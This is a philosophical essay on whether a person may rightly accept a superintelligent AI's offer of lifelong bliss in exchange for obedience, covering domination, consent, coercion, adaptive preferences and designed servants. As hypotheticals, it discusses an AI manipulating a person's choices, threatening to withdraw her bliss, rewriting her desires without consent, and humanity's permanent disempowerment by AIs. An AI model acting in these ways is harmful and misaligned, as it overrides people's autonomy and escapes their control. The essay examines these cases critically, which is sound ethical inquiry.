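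Suppose two nuns have taken the same vow of obedience, and a friend asks each why she lets the abbess run her life. The first explains what she thinks obedience does for a person, listens to the friend's complaint about the abbess's latest decision, and admits that some of it is fair. The second says that the abbess wants her to obey, and just repeats this when the friend asks why that settles the matter. On Westlund's view, the nun who can discuss her vow may well be autonomous, though she obeys exactly as much as the other. The nun who can only repeat the abbess's wishes looks like a case of the extreme, self-abnegating deference that Westlund thinks undermines responsibility for self.

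Anna could pass this test on the day she accepts, especially if she has thought about the offer for a year, but it is less clear that she would still pass ten years later. If the AI makes her bliss depend on obedience, it has a reason to make doubts feel slightly unpleasant, and she may stop having them. It could also give her excellent answers to every objection her sister might raise. She would then sound like the nun who can discuss her vow, but she would be answerable only if a good objection could still change her mind.

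Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-Written Lives*, argues that certain kinds of deference undermine autonomy because they amount to one person ruling another, which differs from ordinary love and care. This can happen even when the deferential person is true to herself and overlooks no good reasons. On this view, even the thoughtful nun loses some autonomy because the abbess rules her, however well she can explain why she allows it. Garnett thinks that a disposition to defer partly cuts a person off from the good of being the author of her own life.

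Westlund and Garnett may both be right about Anna. She may be fully responsible for accepting the offer, and the AI may still largely decide how she lives after that.

### The kind master

Hill, Westlund and Garnett are concerned with what a subservient person does or thinks, while republican philosophers are more concerned with what whoever has power over that person could do. Their republicanism is a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American political party. Its standard example is a slave whose master lets him do whatever he likes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans think the slave is unfree because the master can interfere whenever he chooses, even if he never does.

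Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the current version of the theory. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent that can do this more or less at will dominates the other person in that choice. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, choosing one's company or moving house. Protection against it need not be perfect, but it must be enough that people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. A person who lacks this protection without knowing it may feel free when they are not.

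Sparrow, who argues that people should not want to be the pets of a friendly superintelligence, bases his argument on Pettit's earlier work. It goes like this:

1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning as it pleases and without having to take account of the other's interests.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them, however well anyone treats them.
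3. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest how it is used and, in the end, stop it.
4. Nobody could stop a superintelligence, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
5. So a superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree, even if it were friendly.

Sparrow points out that people who worry about making AI friendly already accept that nobody could stop the AI. They worry about its motives because they expect to have no other protection.

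Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. A more modest AI might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but notes that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them, whereas they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

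Sparrow admits that a guarantee that the AI would never turn against people would strain republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence like that, and he fears that making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

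Sparrow's argument relies heavily on the difference between an AI that never will want to harm people and one that never can. Even an AI that is unable to want to harm people could do so if, impossibly, it did want to. So Sparrow has to allow that some limits inside an agent protect people as well as limits outside it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit has allowed something similar for disabling internal obstacles, such as phobias. If a friendly AI could no more hurt Anna than someone terrified of spiders could pick up a tarantula, it is hard to see why a republican should say it dominates her.

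### Whether an unused power makes anyone unfree

Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free by the republican standard. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. None is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together, though none plans to. Republicans don't count kindness as protection, so they should say that the masters jointly dominate him. But everyone is in much the same position, because enough of anyone's neighbours could always gang up on them.

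The state can't solve this problem, because it is powerful enough to dominate people itself. Republican theorists say that citizens keep it in check by being ready to resist it together. According to Simpson, citizens who can join forces against a government can also join forces against any individual citizen. He concludes that people can be free even when only conscience restrains those around them.

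Simpson also describes a Dalit, a man at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, drawing water from a village well that higher castes also use. If an angry Brahmin is looking for help to attack him, the man is at the mercy of the bystanders. Now suppose that every villager has sincerely rejected caste, and he draws his water without a thought of danger. If Simpson is right, this change in the villagers' beliefs can be enough to make him free, even though nothing else has changed.

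Pettit replies that critics like Simpson confuse a power that some agent has with the possibility of such an agent coming to exist. He imagines a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him up if he told a newcomer to get out. He thinks this group already dominates the newcomer, while people who might one day form such a group, but don't know that they could, do not yet dominate anyone.

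This reply helps Sparrow, because a superintelligence is a single agent that already exists in the story and knows what it can do. Simpson's conclusion threatens his view more. If conscience is sometimes enough to keep people free, perhaps an AI's friendliness is enough too. But when a few villagers go back to persecuting Dalits, the others can step in, whereas nobody can step in if the AI changes. That risk is a good reason to fear the AI more than the village, but it disappears if the AI is certain to stay kind. The remaining disagreement may be a matter of emphasis. Simpson points out that the same facts can sound like servitude or like freedom, depending on whether a sentence about the master ends with her power to interfere or with her decision not to use it.

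Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans misdescribe what is wrong with having a kind master. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls the concern with domination an unstable mixture of a wish for protection against invasion and an objection to social hierarchy. A lenient master's slave suffers no invasion but still ranks beneath another human being. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny suggests that the objection to hierarchy also explains why employees resent certain kinds of bossing even when the job benefits them and violates none of their rights.

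Kolodny also holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. If so, an AI can't be Anna's superior, and her position lacks what he finds most objectionable in slavery. But Pettit reports that Kolodny's reasons concern collective bodies, such as states, which it makes little sense to rank above or below a person. A superintelligence that has one will and talks to Anna every morning is more like a master than a state is. And if a company owns the AI and decides what it orders, Anna has human superiors, even if she never meets them.

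Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends a narrower republicanism that she takes from Dorothea Gädeke. On this account, the ability to interfere with someone is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural inequality of power. Neighbours who might gang up on someone no longer count as dominating them. A superintelligence probably does, although Gädeke has in mind positions that social norms create, such as a husband's traditional position over his wife, and excludes opportunistic power that comes purely from an agent's own resources. An AI's intelligence is its own resource, but once millions of people have promised to obey it, it also has a social position.

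Sparrow's conclusion that a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree therefore convinces only those who accept that power can do this even if it is never used. Neither critic refutes the more cautious conclusion that if people build something they can't stop and are wrong about its motives, they will have no way to correct the mistake. Sparrow takes his argument as a reason to reconsider AI research, and the cautious conclusion also supports doing so.

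Neither conclusion gives Anna much reason to refuse the offer. If she refuses, the superintelligence can still do what it likes with her, and her old life continues only because the AI lets it. Accepting would therefore make her subservient but no more dominated than she already is. Sparrow allows that some circumstances might justify agreeing to become an AI's pet, and already being in its power might be one of them.

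### Contented slaves

Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were happy and therefore lacked nothing. In 1857 the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh called them the happiest people in the world, and a year later James Henry Hammond told the US Senate that they were "happy, content, unaspiring". Fitzhugh argued that masters fed and housed their slaves even when they were too young or too old to work, while Northern employers looked after nobody. With bliss in place of food and shelter, the same argument supports accepting the superintelligence's offer.

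Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, quotes both men to warn people against giving up their autonomy to AI. (He places their argument in the Civil War, but both were writing before it began in 1861.) He answers them by citing Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and published his autobiography in 1845. Northerners had taken slaves' singing as a sign of contentment. Douglass replied that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy", and that one might as well call a castaway happy because he sings on his desolate island. Slaves also tended to say they were content when asked, he explained, because owners sent spies among them and might sell those who complained.

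Douglass disputed the facts, arguing that the slaves were not happy and that the signs of happiness visitors reported were worthless as evidence. Krook goes further and claims that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy, citing Stockholm syndrome, in which captives become attached to their captors. But an attachment formed in terror may not feel unpleasant, even if it is a bad guide to how the captive has been treated. In any case, the thought experiment rules out this kind of answer, because Anna's bliss is real and she isn't pretending to be happy out of fear of the AI.

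Slavery would have been wrong even if every slave had been happy. Buccola (2015) finds the basis for this in Douglass's account of human dignity, which holds that people have rights because they can reason, understand morality, choose how to act and see themselves as having a past and a future. Happy slaves have these abilities too, so an owner who sells their children still wrongs them.

This answer applies only partly to Anna, because she agreed to the arrangement and the slaves did not. Happiness does not excuse taking someone's freedom, but it does not follow that nobody may give their own away. Whether a person can validly sign a contract of slavery is a question about consent. The moral answer does, however, expose a gap in one defence of the offer. Someone who cites Anna's delight after ten years as proof that she has lost nothing is reasoning as Fitzhugh did, and needs a further premise,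 such as the hedonist's claim that only pleasure makes a life go well.

Douglass also wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". This is partly why slaveholders tried to stop slaves from learning to read. An AI that kept Anna content by dulling her mind would damage the abilities that, on Douglass's account, give her rights. But it might not need to dull her mind. Anna could be a sharp, well-read nurse who obeys because obeying feels wonderful, and Douglass's remark would not apply to her.

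### A right to leave

Now suppose the AI adds that Anna may leave whenever she likes. According to Pettit's summary, Kolodny thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable when they are easy to escape, brief, limited in scope or governed by egalitarian rules, or when the people involved are equals at some deeper level. The original bargain lasts for life and covers everything, so a right to leave would improve it considerably.

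Simpson uses an example to explain how republicans can accept some interference. A drinker gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and the friend promises to return it only with 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes with his drinking but does not dominate him, because the interference is on the drinker's own terms. Anna's obedience would also be on her own terms if she could always leave. But the drinker could break open the cabinet if his friend kept the key, whereas Anna could do nothing if the AI refused to let her go. A republican should say that she has a right to leave only as long as the AI allows it. On Simpson's view, the AI's reliability may be enough, and in this story it always keeps its word.

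She would also need a life to go back to. After twenty years she may have no savings and an out-of-date nursing qualification, and her sister may have stopped calling. If the AI meant her to have a real choice, it would have to pay wages into an account for her, keep her training up to date, give her time for her family, and help her cope with the drop to ordinary moods.

Anna can be subservient even with the best right to leave. The man whose brother runs his life is subservient, though he has always been free to ignore his brother. If Anna never thinks of leaving, the right makes her no less subservient. But if she seriously considers leaving every year and decides that the bargain is still worth it, her obedience rests on her own judgement, and she is more like a soldier who keeps re-enlisting.

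### When a whole society accepts

Finally, suppose that everyone accepts, and after some decades nobody can reverse it. Krook expects something like this even without bliss. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do, so people hand over more and more to it and lose their skills in critical thinking, making decisions and looking after each other. Institutions come to prefer the AI's choices and resist human ones. In the end the whole species is under a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone who can't manage them. Krook argues from analogy and present trends, so this is more a possibility to take seriously than a forecast. Unlike an ordinary conservator, though, the AI would not answer to a court, because none would be left to hear an appeal on humanity's behalf.

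Anna's right to leave would then be worth very little. She could stop obeying, but there might be no farm, hospital or school that people still knew how to run. Everyone she met would have made the same choice and would feel very happy about it, so there would be no outsider to ask her why she obeys, as the friend asked the nuns.

If only half of a society accepts, the servants may come to rank below their free neighbours, which is the kind of inferiority Kolodny objects to. This objection doesn't apply if everyone serves the same AI on the same terms, because nobody then ranks below any other human being. Most people would presumably still find universal, irreversible acceptance more alarming, which suggests that inferiority to other people isn't their only worry.

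*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which AIs that care slightly about humanity let it live very well but never give back control. The AIs have no use for human labour, so they have no reason to make anyone's life worse. Humanity loses nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach, and individuals lose the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. People in bliss might not miss the galaxies, but a commenter on the essay raised a more pressing problem. If the AIs came to value humans slightly less than other uses for the same resources, humanity would go extinct, quickly or slowly. The survival of a society that can't reverse its choice to obey therefore depends on the AI's motives never changing.

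If Anna is wrong to accept, the mistake harms one life, and other people can see how she is doing before they decide. If a whole society accepts and then finds it was wrong, it loses only some years, provided it can still turn back. If it can't, everyone born later must live with the consequences of a choice they never made.

Waiting also causes an irreversible loss, since people who die unhappy in the meantime never get the bliss. But as long as the offer stays open, a society that waits can still accept it later. It could also let most people accept while some stay out, perhaps taking turns, so that somebody always remembers how to run a hospital and can tell the others what they have noticed.

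## Whether agreeing to the offer would count as consent

Consent makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. Likewise, if Anna validly consents to the bliss offer, she can't complain that the AI wrongs her by giving her orders, even if everyone she knows thinks she chose badly. But people can say yes without validly consenting. Doctors and courts usually want to know whether the person understood what she was agreeing to, was fit to decide, and was free from coercion and manipulation. A careful AI could probably meet these conditions on the day Anna accepts. If she says ten years later that she would do it all again, that agreement counts for much less.

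### Information, competence and manipulation

Before an operation, a surgeon explains the procedure, its risks and the alternatives. The AI could tell Anna more about the bliss than any surgeon could about an operation, since it can presumably predict the side effects. But she knows much less about what she would have to do in return, because she is agreeing to orders that nobody has thought of yet. Army recruits also agree to orders they can't foresee, but the law limits what an officer can order, and most recruits eventually go home. The AI could help by telling Anna what it expects to ask of her, such as working with gravel for eleven years and then moving to Norway. If it can make such forecasts but withholds them, she is deciding with far less information than it has.

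A person is competent to consent, roughly, if she can understand the facts, see that they apply to her, weigh them and reach a decision. Before she has felt any bliss, Anna can do all of this as well as anyone. After a free week of it, she may not be able to weigh anything against having more. Trials of prescribed heroin raise a similar problem because they need the consent of heroin addicts. The philosopher Louis Charland argued in 2002 that a compulsive need for the drug makes addicts unfit to consent. Critics replied that addicts often turn heroin down when they have a good enough reason. Whoever is right about heroin, the AI could lower the risk by giving Anna six months of ordinary life between the free week and her decision. She would then know what it was offering and might have recovered enough to refuse, though a week of bliss might leave a craving as lasting as those from some drugs.

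Manipulation is harder to rule out. Suppose the AI can tell that Anna will say yes if it mentions the gravel last and no if it mentions the gravel first. Both versions are true and leave nothing out. The AI has to mention the gravel at some point, so it knowingly decides her answer by choosing when. Human salespeople mostly have to guess what effect the order will have. The AI could leave the explaining to people who can't predict Anna so well, such as her sister and a lawyer, or let a second superintelligence with nothing to gain make the best case for refusing. Anna may still be easy to sway, but the AI that wants her obedience would no longer be choosing her answer.

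### Threats and offers

Most discussion of coercion starts from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, one person coerces another if he sets out to stop her doing something and credibly tells her that he will make doing it less attractive than not doing it, and she refrains partly for that reason. Nozick thought coercion normally requires a threat. But threats and offers both take the form "I will do this if you do that, and otherwise not". For example, a robber could say "Your money or your life", but so could a drug company with an expensive cure.

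Nozick tells them apart by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. Refusing a threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and refusing an offer would not. The robber's victim gets hurt if she keeps her wallet, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep theirs, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who turns down a travel agent's package gets no holiday, which is normal for people who don't pay for one, so the agent is making an offer. If Anna refuses the bliss, she gets her old life, just as if the AI had never spoken to her. By Nozick's test, the AI is making her an offer and isn't coercing her.

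"Expected" can mean what people predict will happen or what they think ought to happen. Nozick imagines a man who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody ought to beat the slave at all. When the two baselines conflict like this, Nozick uses the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

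So it matters whether anyone owes Anna what the AI is offering. Suppose she has been in severe pain for years and the AI could cure her without giving anything up. Arguably, it ought to cure her without conditions. If so, a proposal to leave her in pain unless she obeys would count as a threat, because it would make her worse off than she ought to be. If Anna were instead reasonably healthy and happy, she would have no such complaint, since hardly anyone thinks that people have a right to feel better than any human ever has.

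Some philosophers think that even a real offer can coerce. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes how Nozick's test helped defenders of free markets, because it implies that an employer who merely offers wages coerces nobody. David Zimmerman objected that whether a wage offer coerces depends on what else the employer has been doing. If a destitute man on an island accepts a pittance because his employer won't let anyone build a boat, Zimmerman thinks the offer coerces him. The bliss offer could be coercive in the same way if the AI quietly suppressed the biotechnology Pearce hopes for to keep its own offer attractive.

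Joel Feinberg's view, explained in Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, is broader still. In one example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thinks this coerces her, though the millionaire did nothing to make the child ill, because she can't accept what will happen if she refuses. A healthy Anna, by contrast, can refuse and be fine. But Feinberg measures coercion by the pressure a person feels, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sufficiently tempting offer would then be coercive too. That seems wrong, because a violinist may be unable to refuse an invitation to join the best orchestra in the world, and nobody would say that the orchestra had forced her.

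Harry Frankfurt gives a better account of when temptation is a problem. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his work, includes his example of a man who can't resist an offer of fame but doesn't want fame to motivate him. Frankfurt thinks the offer coerces this man because he is driven by a desire he would rather not act on. The violinist, by contrast, is delighted to want what she wants. Anna could be in either position. If she lies awake after her free week wishing she could turn the AI down, but then accepts, Frankfurt would say the AI had coerced her.

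Kiener also mentions prisoners, who may feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks or offers, because guards control so much of their lives. An adult dealing with a superintelligence could easily feel the same. The AI can promise Anna that nothing will happen to her if she refuses, but she can refuse freely only if she believes that promise.

### Once the AI can take the bliss away

Suppose Anna accepted the offer five years ago. Unconditional bliss would give her no reason to obey, so the AI makes her bliss depend on obedience. This morning it tells her to sort gravel or lose the bliss.

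Nozick describes a similar case, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for money announces that he will now supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. Perhaps the dealer ought not to sell drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick compares the new terms with the usual ones and counts them as a threat. Anna usually has bliss and would rather keep it, so on this reasoning the AI is threatening her.

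The AI could reply that Anna normally gets bliss only on the days she obeys, so losing it when she refuses leaves her no worse off than usual. An employer isn't threatening people when he doesn't pay them for staying at home. Whether the AI is right depends on what it and Anna agreed. If she signed up for a day's bliss in return for each day's obedience, the AI is behaving like the employer, but if it promised her bliss for life and added the condition later, it is behaving like the dealer.

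Frankfurt would compare Anna's situation with what would have happened if the AI had never intervened. When a shopkeeper raises his prices, his customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Without the AI, Anna would now be forty-five and have her old ups and downs. By this comparison, she would face a threat if losing the bliss left her in agony for months, but not if it just returned her to that life. Frankfurt adds that refusing to help someone can also be a threat when she can't get the help elsewhere, badly needs it, and has to accept unfair terms to get it. After five years of bliss, Anna may well meet the first two conditions. Whether the terms are unfair depends on the order. An afternoon of gravel seems reasonable for a day of bliss, but never seeing her sister again does not.

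Even a real threat may be too mild to invalidate consent. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to break a person's windows unless she consents to something, when she could avoid the damage another way or claim compensation afterwards. The threat of a drop from +100 to +70 on Pearce's scale may be similarly mild, since Anna could hardly say that it left her no choice, but the threat of a drop into agony would not be.

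Even if the AI seriously threatens Anna now, she may still have consented at the start. People who take out a mortgage agree that the bank may take their house if they stop paying, and a reminder from the bank doesn't cancel that agreement. But the threat undermines any consent she gives later. If the AI asks her every January whether she wants to continue, and she knows that saying no means months of agony, her yes is weak evidence of what she wants.

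### Whose wish it is

An AI that makes Anna want to obey doesn't need to threaten her. Suppose she turns down the offer, but the AI alters her brain overnight anyway, so that she wakes up longing to obey. It also makes her approve of the longing, so when she asks herself whether this is who she wants to be, she finds that it is.

Frankfurt's paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is about the desires people have about their own desires. Frankfurt compares two addicts who crave heroin equally and both take it. One hates his craving and the other is glad of it, and only the second has the will he wants. For Frankfurt, whether an act is a person's own depends on whether her higher-order desires support the desire she acts on, wherever any of them came from. Anna's do, so on this view her obedience is her own. Frankfurt accepted this sort of consequence, and later wrote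 that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she then does. His position is understandable, since nobody chose the character they started with. But it makes autonomy easy for an AI to produce, because once the AI has installed a desire to obey, it need only install a desire to have that desire.

John Christman thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. Roughly, it is hers if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to it, and if she can judge this without self-deception or outside interference. When Anna hears what the AI did, she may be horrified, in which case the wish to obey isn't hers. But an AI that can make her approve of the wish can also make her approve of the method, and then she will say it was the best thing that ever happened to her. Christman can discount that answer because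 the AI interfered with the thinking that produced it, and Anna refused the last time she thought about the matter unaided.

Alfred Mele's account leads to the same verdict without relying on Anna's answers. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells Mele's story of Ann, a hard-working graduate student, and Beth, who is not hard-working but is thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth until her mind matches Ann's in every way that matters. Intuitively, Ann still governs herself and Beth no longer does, even though the two now think alike. Mele's explanation is that the hypnosis bypassed Beth's ability to control her mental life and left her with values that she can't in practice shed; the AI did both of these things to Anna.

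Now suppose Anna knew about the alteration beforehand and agreed to it. This changes nothing for Frankfurt, but it matters a great deal for Christman, because Anna considered the process with a clear head and did not resist it. Mele also makes an exception for people who arrange such changes in themselves. On both historical views, whether Anna's later devotion is her own depends on the quality of her original consent. It may be hers if she agreed after a year's thought, but it probably isn't if she agreed at the end of a free week of bliss.

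### Preferences that adjust to circumstances

Even an AI that never touches Anna's brain will change what she wants, because people get used to things. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when it adjusts to limited options without the person noticing, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Deliberately learning to like what one has is different, as when a pianist who loses the use of a hand sets out to love teaching.

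If Anna can't leave, she may come to find the idea of running her own life tiring and a bit silly because she can't have it, which Elster calls sour grapes. He observes that someone who is free to do a thing, and also free not to, can't want it merely because she has no choice. So Anna's contentment would be better evidence that she wants this life if she could leave it.

Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. A man who moves to a village where the only thing to do is walk, and who comes to love walking, has no reason to give it up just because he once preferred the opera. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference when he thinks about it. The man in the village passes, and Anna would too. But her endorsement is weak evidence if the AI has made doubts unpleasant, because endorsement counts most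 when the person could have reached the opposite answer.

### Choosing a life one can't imagine

The American philosopher L. A. Paul raises a difficulty about the choice itself. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it love it and tell her she can't understand until she tries. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they care about. She argues that people can't choose such experiences in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would like best, because they can't imagine what the experience will be like and it will change what they like. She suggests that they can still choose rationally if their aim is to discover what the new life is like.

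Anna has never felt anything near +100, so a year of thought may prepare her less than it seems to. Friends who had already accepted would be no more help than Paul's vampires. Her choice is easier in one way than the choice to have children, because the AI has told her, truthfully, that she will enjoy the result, while people thinking of having children don't know whether they will. Doctors also don't require patients to imagine the result of an operation. Someone born deaf, for example, can consent to an implant that will let her hear. Paul's argument may show that Anna can't choose rationally in the ordinary way, but her consent could still be valid, because people are entitled to make choices they can't fully justify.

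### Whether later contentment settles the matter

People can be glad of choices that weren't good ones, so the AI couldn't dismiss concerns about its offer just by pointing out that in ten years Anna will certainly say she is glad she accepted. A woman who had a baby at fourteen may be glad of it at thirty because she loves her son, yet still hope that her own daughter waits. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has used cases like this to show that "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason for doing something.

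Anna's gladness is even less informative, because the AI would have made her glad whatever it did with her life. Even if a hedonist is right that the choice turned out well for her, a good outcome doesn't make up for a lack of consent. Bales describes a husband who changes his wife's order to something healthier while she is away from their restaurant table. He may act wrongly even if she ends up no worse off, and presumably even if she enjoys the meal.

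### Selling oneself into slavery

The original bargain lasts for life, so even informed and unforced agreement raises the question of whether people can sign away their freedom. John Stuart Mill thought they could not, although he generally opposed interfering with adults for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he says that others should warn a man who is about to cross a dangerous bridge, but let him cross if he knows the danger and still wants to. Yet he thought that a contract to become a slave should be void. Mill argues that people let a man make his own choices out of regard for his liberty. If he sells himself, he gives up all future use of that liberty, so it is no longer a reason to respect his choice. "It is not freedom," Mill writes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." In *Principles of Political Economy*, he argues more practically that people are usually the best judges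 of their own interests, but not when they decide irrevocably today what will be good for them in the distant future.

According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, Nozick rejected the idea that some rights are inalienable, and thought a free system would let adults sell themselves into slavery as long as nobody coerced them. On this view, Anna's choice should be respected because her life is hers to give away, regardless of how much freedom the choice leaves her.

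Mill's main argument seems to prove too much. A patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion also gives up all future use of her liberty, but few of Mill's admirers would force one on her. The difference may be that a slave contract needs other people to enforce it by bringing back a runaway, and a court can refuse to do that without forcing anyone to do anything. So Mill's argument is a strong reason not to enforce Anna's promise, but a weak reason to stop her from keeping it one day at a time. But this AI doesn't need a court, since it would still control the bliss after a judge had declared the contract void. Mill's practical argument worries ordinary people more than legal theorists, because a woman who accepts for life at forty is also deciding for herself at eighty.

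### People designed to want to serve

An AI could avoid the question of consent by creating people who want to obey from the start, since babies can't agree to anything. The philosophers Steve Petersen and Adam Bales disagree about whether it is wrong to design willing servants. Both write about artificial beings that humans design to serve them, whereas in Anna's bargain a human would obey an AI.

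In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building robots with human-level minds that love doing laundry. He thinks they would not be slaves, since slaves work against their will. He also thinks no one would be using them merely as a means, because the robots would be pursuing their own ends when they did laundry.

In a later essay, *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build any person, of flesh or metal. Natural selection might one day produce humans who like nothing more than helping others, and the machine could build an exact duplicate of one. He argues that it would be odd to call the evolved human free and the duplicate unfree. He also doubts that the laundry robot is a victim, because it would not have existed without its love of laundry, so nobody has made it worse off. But he insists that a robot that reasons its way out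 of that love must be free to stop doing laundry. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that "there is something ethically fishy here", but he distrusts it because such gut reactions have a poor record when people judge those unlike them.

Bales thinks that designing servants to want to serve impairs their autonomy, even if they are happy, do nothing immoral, could leave at any time and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. Such a servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and its other desires likewise all derive from what humans want. Bales thinks it hardly governs itself and, like Hill's deferential wife, fails to respect its own value. He also objects to how it got its desires. On Mele's account, its designers compelled it to want to serve, because it can't shed that desire and has no others that might lead it to try. Bales prefers to say that designers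 who direct an agent's whole will toward what they want are treating it as a tool.

Because Bales thinks history matters to autonomy, he can say that Petersen's human and duplicate differ, just as Ann and Beth do. He also denies that an act has to make someone worse off to be wrong. He cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child would not otherwise exist, and may be better off than if it had never lived, but the couple still act wrongly. Chomanski (2019), in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, also opposes building obedient servants, but because he thinks their designers show something like the vice of manipulativeness, even if the servants turn out to be autonomous.

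Petersen's defence justifies humans designing robots better than it justifies an AI designing humans. He takes it as obvious that changing an existing person's desires against her will is wrong. That rules out altering Anna without her agreement, and it seems to rule out conditioning babies with electric shocks, as the World State does in *Brave New World*. But Petersen finds it surprisingly difficult to say why designing humans from scratch would be wrong. One explanation he considers, from Aristotle, is that there may be a way human beings are meant to live, and that engineering people away from it engineers them away from their own good. Petersen replies that robots have no such natural way of life. Even if he is right, that reply doesn't apply to humans, so someone who accepts the explanation could allow designing robots to do laundry and still condemn designing people to do it.

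Part of Bales's argument is weaker when applied to humans. His AI servants want nothing except to serve, whereas a human born with a wish to obey would also get hungry and curious and fall in love. If she could shed many of her desires, or had developed them for herself, she might be fairly autonomous by Mele's standard. But the AI would still be treating her as a tool. Bales worries that this objection may project human needs on to machines, but that worry doesn't apply when the servants are human.

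The hardest case for Bales is Anna, if she asked the AI to change her. In that case the AI imposed nothing on her, so he has much less reason to object to how she got her desires. But he also objects to their content, and that objection does not depend on how she got them. On his view, a woman who wants only what the AI wants has lost much of her autonomy, even if she gave it up freely and knew what she was doing.

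## The argument from childhood dependence

Parents decide where their children live, what they eat and when they go to bed. Children never consent to this authority, but most people look back on it without feeling wronged. A defender of the bliss offer can therefore argue that Anna's consent matters less than it seems. The argument depends on how much obeying a superintelligence is like obeying a parent.

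### The argument at its strongest

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children live under the will of others.
2. Living this way is not bad for them.
3. Adults stand to a superintelligence as children stand to adults.
4. So lifelong subservience to a superintelligence need not be bad for adults.

If the argument works, lifelong obedience is not in itself a reason for Anna to refuse the offer, so the bliss doesn't have to make up for it. She might still have good reasons to refuse.

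Each premise has some support. Children need direction. The English philosopher John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a child set free before it can reason would live as wretchedly as an animal. On the gap in ability, Krook cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares a superintelligence dealing with people to an adult talking to a three-year-old. The adult can get the child to do almost anything. A three-year-old may also be wrongly sure that she can cross the road by herself, and perhaps Anna is just as wrong to be sure that she can choose a career.

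An obvious objection is that childhood ends, whereas Anna's obedience is lifelong. The defender can reply with the case of a girl who dies of leukaemia at ten, having spent her whole life under her parents' will. Her life was far too short, but nobody would call it a life of servitude. So obedience can apparently last a whole lifetime without spoiling it. Anna would even have an advantage over the girl, because Anna was at least asked whether she would obey.

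### Who benefits from a child's obedience

The phrase "under the will of others" covers several different conditions. A newborn depends on other people for everything but obeys nobody, while a six-year-old depends on her parents and is supposed to obey them. Neither is subservient. The six-year-old often resists when told to put on her shoes, and when she does put them on, she mostly benefits herself, since the shoes are for going to school.

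Locke thought that parents have power over their children only because they have a duty to look after them until they can reason for themselves. He called this power "rather the privilege of children, and duty of parents". In his view, a father who stops caring for his child loses his authority, and a foster father who takes the child in gains it. Even a good father has no right to what his children earn or what other people give them. *Special Agents*, a more recent essay on parental authority, also lists a duty to promote the child's interests as part of the parent-child relationship, and adds that the same relationship would be oppressive between adults.

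In the bliss offer, Anna works for the AI's purposes. A closer parallel from childhood would be a father who makes his daughter sort gravel every afternoon, sells the gravel, keeps the money and pays her in sweets. Even if she adored the sweets and ran to the gravel pit after school, most people would think he was misusing her. If Anna's bargain resembles this kind of childhood, the claim that such a childhood isn't bad for the child needs an argument, and pointing to ordinary childhoods doesn't supply one.

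Children have often worked for their parents. For most of history they herded goats and minded babies, and Locke allowed poor parents to make their children work for their keep. But the household is the child's too, and she shares in what her work provides, such as the dinner she helps to cook. Longer hours are harder to defend. Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, notes that philosophers usually object to child labour because it leaves children badly prepared for adult life. She thinks it may also deprive them of things they can enjoy fully only as children, though whether a particular job is worth it depends heavily on the circumstances.

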